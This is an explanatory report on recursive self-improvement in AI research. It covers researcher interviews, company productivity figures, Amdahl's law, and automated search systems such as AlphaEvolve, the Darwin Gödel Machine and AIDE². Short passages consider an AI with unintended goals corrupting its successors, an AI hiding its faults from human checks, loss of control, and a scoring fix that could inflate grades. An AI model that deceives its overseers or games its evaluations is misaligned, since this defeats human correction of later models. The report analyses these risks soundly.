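Clark and Ngo could both be right if AI automates its own development by 2028 and the gains then come slowly. Schulman and O'Neill disagree more directly. O'Neill thinks researchers will still need time to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. Millidge found Schulman's two years plausible if AI can run a series of experiments and learn from the results.

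### What 25 researchers said

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to discuss the automation of AI research, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies, four used to, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve RSI. But 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about compute, so some participants doubted explosive growth without dismissing RSI. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

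Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The participants offered several explanations. Company staff see new models early and talk about the subject at work, and their leaders encourage this. Academics get credit for being critical, and one student said that anyone who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". People who expect automated research may also be more likely to join the companies, and the companies have investors to impress. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change.

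None of this shows what share of AI researchers hold each view. Only 14% of those invited took part. Field and colleagues found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably included few people who find the subject uninteresting. One researcher devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. Some of the counts may also be unreliable. In the summary, 17 of the 25 expected companies to increasingly reserve such AI for internal use, while in the results, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep it internal.

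The interviews are more useful as a record of reasons. They are over a year old, and some participants may have changed their minds now that AI writes most of the code at leading companies.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

Ord gives four reasons why RSI could be extremely dangerous, and they depend to different degrees on who is right about the pace.

Even without an intelligence explosion, RSI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps to design both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, by contrast, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

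A single AI with goals its developers didn't intend could also deliberately corrupt every AI after it. Even without such intent, small faults might accumulate. Clark calculates that a method of keeping AI aligned that is 99.9% accurate in each generation would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. This calculation leaves out any corrections along the way, so it is too pessimistic if people check each generation well. But Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce less that people can read and to leave them less time to read it. An AI that hides its faults would be even harder to check.

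Ord's other two reasons depend more on a sharp acceleration. One is that if each new model is far more capable than the last, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful models do. The other is that the leader's advantage grows. If the leader's pace rises tenfold, a six-month lead amounts to five years of progress at today's rate. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten to strike first. They add that the spread of technology between rivals could limit this.

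Chan and colleagues include human extinction among the possible results of losing control. Lambert calls it "very religious" to go from thousands of busy agents, or from incidents like the Hugging Face attack, to extinction. An AI that excels at AI research might also be much less capable in other fields. Some of the Georgetown participants thought it would need costly new data, or long trial and error, before it could do much in them. That would give governments some time to respond.

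Narayanan sees the human bottleneck as a safeguard as well as a limit, because it gives people chances to notice trouble and step in. But companies have a strong incentive to get rid of it. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people slow the research down, companies will "try to remove the humans, by all means".

The most hopeful reply is that automated researchers could also work on safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune considers self-improving AI inevitable and wants to use it to make AI development safer. Anthropic thinks sufficiently well-aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they can't. Some early evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But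 people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The reply holds only if companies give safety research enough of their chips and people can tell a real solution from one that merely scores well. It is weakest in the most dangerous case, an AI with bad intentions, because such an AI would be a poor choice to do the safety research.

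### Where the views part

Toner and colleagues note that when models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic could conclude that they lacked general intelligence, while an optimist could blame poor software tools that someone would soon fix. Narrower questions make it harder for either side to explain away the results.

Clark thinks faster coding already makes research faster, while Narayanan expects much of the gain to disappear before it reaches the final product. People also disagree about whether AI can judge its own results. Patel argues that AI research has plenty of objective measures of success, such as how well a model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, answers that most of the work is defining measures that a model can't game.

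Progress also depends on the supply of training data and the choice of research. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress, so models would have to learn more from data they make and check themselves. Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, whereas Lambert thinks the intuition of the best few researchers will remain a bottleneck.

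Even if AI can do all of this, each round's gains must still keep up with the growing difficulty of the problems, the premise missing from Good's argument.

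## Does faster coding mean faster research?

Companies have handed coding to AI more completely than any other part of AI research, so it is the best place to look for an effect on the overall pace of research. Anthropic and OpenAI have published impressive figures, but most of these count activity, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. People who measure something closer to results, such as how fast the models improve, find much smaller gains.

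### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic's staff merged into production, according to Anthropic. In early 2025, before the company previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% conservative because its system fails to trace some lines to Claude, and the untraced lines also include code generated by other programs rather than written by people. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. Neither figure measures how much faster people work, since an engineer who dictates every small edit to an agent and one who hands over a week's project could both reach 100%.

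Output per engineer comes closer to measuring speed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it. It climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. The timing strongly suggests that AI caused the increase. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

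Some of the extra code is also for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would never have assigned a person to make them.

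The third figure is a self-estimate from March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model compared with what they would produce on the same kinds of projects without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought hard about the biases in such a question. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

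The company's overall estimate is much lower than its staff's. In a public report in August, it described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. The staff's and the company's estimates could both be right. If much of what researchers produce has to wait for something else, each of them can produce four times as much while the company's research less than doubles in speed.

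OpenAI's best-known figure adds up the running time of all its agents, including those that other agents start, and divides by eight hours. In mid-August the total was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. By October it was 5.7 per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and more than two-thirds of researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Time an agent spends on a dead end counts as much as time spent on a breakthrough, both in this total and in figures for spending. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices in October, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. This spending shows that OpenAI expects a large return, but doesn't show whether it gets one.

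Success rates are more informative. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier read through researchers' sessions, estimate how long a person would have taken over each task, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The November update gives the share of delegated tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
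| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI concedes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may just have learned what to delegate. The September method also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could inflate the agents' success rate, since work that nobody can confirm as a success is often unsuccessful. Anthropic reports a much higher rate, 76% in May on its most open-ended coding tasks, but it has Claude judge the sessions and uses different categories, so the gap is weak evidence of whose agents are better.

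### Developers outside the AI companies

In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR ran the best-known controlled experiment on AI and programming, which is now mostly of historical interest. They gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether to allow AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

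The tools in that trial were much weaker than today's agents. METR's *February 2026 progress report* cites newer data that leaned towards a speedup, but METR had trouble getting a fair comparison because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date. The finding that developers' self-estimates are unreliable has held up better, and Anthropic cites METR's research on it as a reason to discount its own staff's answers.

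In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a later and larger case, following 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer merged. The company put no limit on AI spending. It reached the goal in the tenth month, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

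AI may not have caused all of that rise. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI, so the effect on the whole company is between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. The exact size is uncertain because developers were not assigned AI at random.

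Output rose only about 12% when a developer first took up the tools. Most of the gain came with accumulated use, so studies that last a few weeks would miss it. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. The researchers think this helps explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, slowed down. Anthropic started in 2021, so nearly all its code belongs to the newer group, where the gain was larger.

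The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of new features and bug fixes also rose faster than the total. AI spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. He and his colleagues concede that none of their checks measures what the extra code accomplished.

It's unclear how well these results apply to AI companies. Research code often has to work for only one experiment and doesn't have to satisfy customers, so code that can be written quickly may be more useful there. But someone still has to choose the experiment, run it and understand the result.

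### Twelve-hour tasks

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how much agents can do alone. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then runs a model on the same tasks. The model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β says how steeply success falls off and h is the horizon. At t = h the chance is exactly one half. A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours, and it may finish much sooner.

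Clark lists the horizon as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 at the end of 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It used to double every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, "at the upper end" of what its tasks can measure. Two more doublings since the spring would bring it to 64 hours by December, but METR would need longer tasks to confirm that.

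The time horizon depends heavily on the choice of 50% reliability. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 was only about 70 minutes. The two horizons together give β ≈ 0.6, which implies that the model had about a 60% chance of success on a six-hour task. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of their four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The comparison is rough because the models, the tasks and the way of estimating task length all differ, but a lower success rate is what one would expect if real research work is harder to hand over than test tasks of the same length.

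METR's tasks come with a clear goal and a way of scoring the answer, while research tasks often start without a settled goal, and it can take weeks to find out that an answer was wrong. METR's tasks are also self-contained, so the model doesn't need to know what a team tried last month. Failure on a test has few consequences, but if an agent gets half of its research tasks right, someone has to work out which half.

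Clark reasonably answers part of this by pointing out that much of an AI researcher's day is spent on jobs that take a few hours, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, and these are now well within the horizon. But a project consists of many such jobs in sequence. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time, and nobody catches the errors, the whole project is right only 11% of the time. Researchers do catch errors, but doing so now takes much of their time.

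### The work that doesn't speed up

Amdahl's law takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a project takes time T, and AI makes a share p of the work s times faster. That share now takes pT/s. The rest still takes (1 − p)T. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

speedup = T / ((1 − p)T + pT/s) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a ten-day project has eight days of coding and two days of other work, making the coding ten times faster cuts it to 0.8 days. The whole project then takes 2.8 days, which is about 3.6 times faster, and the other work goes from 20% of the total time to 71%. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take two days, so it can never run more than five times faster.

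| Share of work that AI speeds up | That share runs 10 times faster | That share runs 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

Code review is one example of the work in the remaining two days. Anthropic names human review as its new bottleneck, and the company that He and colleagues studied shows how review can become one. The number of pull requests there grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author. If the two days in the ten-day project were spent entirely on review, and review took 20% longer, the speedup would fall from 3.6 to 3.1.

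The company dealt with this by letting people review a smaller share of pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

So far this seems to have done no obvious damage, as developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before. But they undo a change only when they notice a bug, and a bug in research code may make a bad method look good without crashing anything.

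### If AI takes over the remainder too

People who expect a large acceleration can accept Amdahl's law and still argue that the slow part of the work will get faster too. In the ten-day project, even infinitely fast coding would save only another 0.8 days. If AI reviewers also cut the two days of review to one, the project would take 1.8 days, making it 5.6 times faster than the original ten. Companies know that the remaining human work is therefore the most valuable thing to automate next.

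Anthropic tested its automated Claude reviewer on past code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had let those bugs through, so Claude's review adds to what people do. The result is weaker evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it would have missed the other two-thirds, and the test did not cover bugs that people catch and Claude might miss.

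Some evidence also comes from outside coding. OpenAI's researchers used to ask other teams for help when their experiments broke. Over 2026 they posted less and less in one of the main internal help channels, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. Counting code leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for a colleague to fix a broken experiment.

Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August is a better guide to the remainder than Claude's share of the code, because it covers all the work and weights each task by the human time it takes. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. If the tasks Claude leads took no time, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times faster. Any further gain has to come from tasks that Claude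 helps with but doesn't lead. The share that Claude leads has been growing fast, though, and the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law rises with it.

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, argues that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could increase the output of code only up to a limit. Suppose that coding took half of an engineer's time and that every project needs a fixed amount of code and of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before, so either AI has sped up much of the other work too, or each project now uses a lot more code. The first would mean faster research, but the second might not. Probably both have happened. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

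The best reason for caution about the remaining work is OpenAI's prediction that, as automation proceeds, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. What remains includes deciding which experiments are worth running and waiting for compute, which isn't human work.

### A measurement that could settle it

A randomised trial inside a frontier company would give the clearest answer. Managers would randomly assign research teams to use either current agents or agents from a year earlier, with the same compute, for six months. They would then compare the teams on algorithmic efficiency, rather than lines of code or hours worked, by measuring how much less compute a standard model needs to reach a fixed score with each team's methods. If the teams with old agents cut the compute by 20% and those with new agents cut it by 40%, progress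 with the new agents would be about 2.3 times as fast, since ln(0.6)/ln(0.8) ≈ 2.3.

No company is likely to volunteer for an experiment that gives half its teams old agents. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, so the experiment would seem like a severe loss to the people who had to approve it. Teams also share what they learn, so the experiment would understate the difference between the groups.

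The nearest thing to such a measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over eleven weeks at the company, a small team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the headline estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

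This measures improvement in models rather than engineers' output, and even the highest of those figures is well below the eightfold rise in code. But there was no control group, so METR had to use judgement in attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The measurement also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind AI does best. Repeating it every few months would still be very useful. If AI is taking over the slower parts of research, the pace of improvement should keep rising well past twice the old rate. If those parts remain bottlenecks, the pace should level off even as engineers keep merging more code.

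## Kernels, training speed and agents that rewrite their own code

Code review and choosing experiments slow research down because they need people. Some work needs far less of either because a program can score every attempt. For example, an automatic test can check the output of a thousand versions of a kernel and time each one, so no engineer has to read them all. If AI's contributions to its own development already compound anywhere, it is most likely in this kind of work.

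### The search loop

Most systems of this kind run the same loop. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve to open problems in mathematics, divides it into a generator that varies programs and an evaluator that scores them. In the original report, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set out the steps in more detail:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.
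2. The system picks an earlier version from its database to be the parent, plus a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually a short edit that replaces particular lines.
4. The system applies the edit, runs the new program and scores it. Weak candidates fail cheap tests early and never reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

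A search that only edits the best program so far can get stuck when every small change makes it worse, even if a very different design would be faster. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a varied population of programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which uses the system to speed up computing on encrypted data, explains that AlphaEvolve balances a program's score against differences in features such as length and complexity.

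Programmers have evolved code this way for decades, but they had to write by hand the rules for changing it. A language model makes changes that are much more likely to work. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of model outputs where its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, so it can use around 100 compute-hours to test a single candidate. It also did worse when Novikov and colleagues gave it only a small language model, which matters for RSI because it means that a better model improves the search.

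### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's main model. Chips multiply large matrices by cutting them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and the memory of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that picks the tile size. It couldn't break the kernel's arithmetic because it changed only the tiling. Half of the matrix shapes that engineers collected guided the search, and the rest tested whether the rule worked on new shapes.

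The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, and this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. People sometimes say that training as a whole became 23% faster, which overstates the time saved about twentyfold.

The two figures together reveal how much of the training time this kernel took up. Call that share f. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast saves a fraction 1 − 1/1.23 of its own time, so

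f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, which gives f ≈ 0.053.

The kernel took up about 5% of training time, or about 4% if "23% faster" means that its running time fell by 23%. Eliminating that running time entirely would have shortened training by only about 5%. Engineers would need 69 successive savings of 1% to halve the training time, and the kernels that take up the most time are usually the ones people have already tuned most.

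AlphaEvolve's other large saving came from scheduling. Google's data centres assign a constant stream of jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory can't take another job even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a formula, a few lines long, for ranking the machines that could take each job. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This figure covers all of Google's computing, not just AI, so it can't be added to the 1%. The saving continues every day, but it won't grow without another discovery.

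The saving in engineers' time may matter more than either. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of skilled work. Google DeepMind's announcement of the same results, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the earlier work took weeks. The saving is large by both accounts, but its exact size is uncertain.

Novikov and colleagues call the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models "moderate" and say the feedback loop takes months. A better model clearly improves the search, but the kernel saved only 1% of Gemini's training time, and 1% more training would hardly improve the next Gemini's ability to find kernels.

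### Newer results, and chips

By May 2026 the system had become a regular part of Google's infrastructure, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. That speed gain is far bigger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had left less to improve and Klarna's search covered more than one kernel.

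Recursive Superintelligence, one of the start-ups named after the idea, has also published results from an automated research system. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* lists record scores on three benchmarks. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Amazon says the system beat a record from two years of human competition. Two years of competition should have used up the easy improvements, so beating the record is more impressive than speeding up new code. But Amazon said this while announcing a $410 million deal with the start-up, so it is not a neutral judge.

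The same loop works on chip designs, because engineers describe circuits in code. In 2025 AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's TPUs, the company's own AI chips. Standard design tools later found the same saving independently, so the chip would have been no worse without AlphaEvolve. A year later Google DeepMind was regularly using AlphaEvolve in TPU design, and its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described one circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next chip. The company gives no figure for how much the circuit improved the chip.

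Chip design often takes years, and the chips then have to be manufactured and installed. If software gets 3% faster every month, a chip that takes two years would have to be twice as fast as the previous one to keep up (1.03²⁴ ≈ 2). Faster chips can still be very valuable because they speed up everything that runs on them, but the long development cycle gives AI far fewer chances to build on its own earlier work.

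### From 3 times to 52 times

Anthropic tests every new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and the gains on this test are much larger. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

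If the original program took 52 minutes to run, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, the human's 13, and Mythos Preview's one. In less than a year, the models went from slightly below that human result to far above it. But the human figure is for at most one working day of effort, so it is weak evidence of what an expert could do in a month.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real training speedup, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A program can run 52 times faster only if at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. A company's main training run can't be nearly that wasteful. If its chips already do 40% of the useful arithmetic they could do at full speed, better code could make the run at most 2.5 times faster, unless it also changed the training method.

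The comparison between models, which resembles a swap test, is more useful. It is good evidence that the later Claude is better at this kind of improvement, but it can't show why. People, more compute and better training data all went into Mythos Preview, and the test doesn't measure how much of the gain came from earlier Claude models' work.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent's harness is also a program, so an agent can run the same kind of search on itself. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses tests instead of the proofs the original Gödel machine would have required. They started with a simple coding agent that had two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

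In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate model reads the records of a task the agent failed and suggests one general improvement, and the agent makes that change to its own code. The new version attempts 10 coding tasks, and the better versions go on to harder tests of up to 200 tasks. A new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, and only about half of them could.

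The chance that the system picks a given agent as a parent is proportional to

w = s / (1 + n),

where s rises with the agent's test score and n is the number of its working children. Good agents get more chances, but an agent with many children already gets fewer, so the search keeps returning to neglected versions.

One run of 80 rounds took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. It raised the agent's score on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark, from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were sensible and fairly ordinary, such as replacing a few lines instead of overwriting a whole file, or trying several solutions and picking the best.

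Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the design to see what mattered:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent does all the rewriting | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always picks the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The system always edits the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained came without any improvement in the agent that did the rewriting. Letting the improved agents rewrite themselves added the other 11, though that run cost about twice as much. The effect is probably real, since three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, compared with 28% when the original agent did the rewriting. But choosing parents from a varied archive mattered about as much as self-improvement.

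The new harness sometimes worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the harness the system had evolved with one model raised the scores of two others by just over one point. Some of the system's changes evidently compensated for one model's weaknesses, and a new model could make those changes useless.

The design assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-improvement is a coding task, but the best coder may not produce the best descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to this design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that evaluates each agent by its whole line of descendants instead.

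One researcher told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code AI should improve. That is true of AlphaEvolve, whose users mark the code that may change. The Darwin Gödel Machine already chooses which parts of its own harness to change, but people choose the benchmark, which largely determines which changes are kept.

### Autoresearch and AIDE²

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an agent that repeatedly edits a single program and keeps each edit that improves a test score. The loop has no archive or population. Weco, a start-up that sells research agents, now uses "autoresearch" for any such loop that works towards a goal set by a person, without a person taking part in every cycle.

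Autoresearch improves the training code but not the agent, so it counts as RSI only under the broad definition. An obvious next step is to add a second loop that improves the first. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) does this with an outer loop that reads the inner loop's code and records, looks for bottlenecks, and writes new search methods for it.

Srikanth and colleagues at Weco built a larger version called AIDE². Its inner agent works on three kinds of research task: training machine-learning models, writing algorithms for hard puzzles, and building harnesses. Every task has a fixed dollar budget, so an agent can't score higher by spending more. The agent sees one set of scores while it works, and the system then grades its final answer on hidden data. An outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one so far. If the average grade goes up, the rewritten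 agent becomes the new starting point.

The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites in eight days, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's commercial agent, the product of two years of human work, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the search. It had learned to spread its effort over several strategies and to summarise its history instead of rereading all of it. The summaries made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter.

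This is a strong result for eight days, but comparing it with two years of human work overstates what the agent achieved. The outer agent, which did all the rewriting, was Weco's commercial agent, so the process relied on those two years of work. One accepted change also fixed a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. That fix could raise the score without making the agent better at research, though it can't explain the results on the outside benchmarks.

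### Whether later rounds went faster

None of these systems changed everything that could limit it.

| System | What changes | What makes the changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A program for some other task | Gemini models | The models and the evaluation function |
| Autoresearch | One program, such as training code | A coding agent | The agent and the score |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The agent itself, with advice from another model | Model weights, benchmark, rule for choosing parents |
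| AIDE², main run | The inner agent's code | Weco's commercial agent | Model weights, tasks, budgets, selection rule and outer agent |

The most detailed record of progress over time is from AIDE², and it shows no acceleration. The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. That is two in the first six steps, five in the next 79 and none in the last 14. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. The gains of MetaRSI-v1, described earlier, also shrank from term to term.

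Even the number of accepted rewrites is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that all 100 agents were equally good and that only luck separated their grades. The second agent would have a one in two chance of setting a record, the third a one in three chance, and so on, so the expected number of accepted rewrites would be

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

Seven is more than that, but not by a wide margin. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the agent improved.

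A slowdown in the main run doesn't rule out compounding, because the improved agents didn't do the rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues tried that separately in what they call an "ignition test". They had two outer agents, Weco's commercial agent and the agent from step 47, each improve the step-47 agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.782 and 0.780. The runs led by the step-47 agent got close to their final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent, which might be a sign of faster improvement but, with three runs each, might also be luck.

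Both averages are also very close to the main run's 0.778. Perhaps the tasks, or the small model that powers the inner agent, make it hard to score much higher. If so, even a much better outer agent would have had trouble raising the score.

### A result that would show compounding

In a convincing experiment, researchers would repeat the swap test along a chain of improvers, each produced by the last, and find that the gains grow, for example from 5 to 7 to 10 points. They would also have to let each agent work on its predecessor's output, where the easy gains are gone. If those gains still grow from round to round, the improver is getting better faster than the problem is getting harder.

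Such an experiment needs many more runs than anyone has published. By a common rule of thumb, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups of runs whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, researchers need about

16 × (σ/δ)² runs in each group.

Reliably detecting a difference between two agents as large as the standard deviation takes 16 runs of each agent. With three runs each, the difference would have to be more than twice the standard deviation. At the pace of the main AIDE² run, 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 128 days in total, though most of them could run in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues call the cost of a decisive test prohibitive, which it may be for a start-up but hardly for a frontier company.

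A loop that changes only the harness will probably run out of improvements, because the model's abilities limit what any harness can achieve. Some researchers are therefore trying to update the model's weights too. *SIA* (An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement, 2026) describes a system from Hexo Labs that updates an agent's harness and weights in the same loop, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights don't change, directs the process. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests a less direct route, in which a better harness leaves better records of its work and developers train later models on them.

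When a model's weights can change, it becomes harder to tell where a gain came from, as with Anthropic's figure of 52. A company could find out by training two versions of its next model with the same compute, one with the improvements the previous model found and one without, and then giving both the same code to speed up. If the version with the improvements did better, and its lead grew when the company repeated the process over several generations, that would be evidence of compounding. Training a frontier model twice would be far too expensive, but a company could try this with small models.

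## Can AI judge its own results?

A program can time a kernel and check its output, but most AI research has no test like that. Nobody can write a quick script to find out whether an explanation for a failed training run is right, or whether a new model will behave well once people rely on it. People make these judgements now, and if AI can't learn to make them, the time people need will limit the pace of research however fast everything else becomes.

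Evaluation also determines whether the loop improves anything. Each round keeps the version with the highest score, and the next round starts from there. A bad idea wastes only one round if the score is accurate, but a flawed score lets the loop keep bad ideas and build on them.

Random error alone can look like progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write a version's score, r, as its true quality plus an error:

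r = u + e

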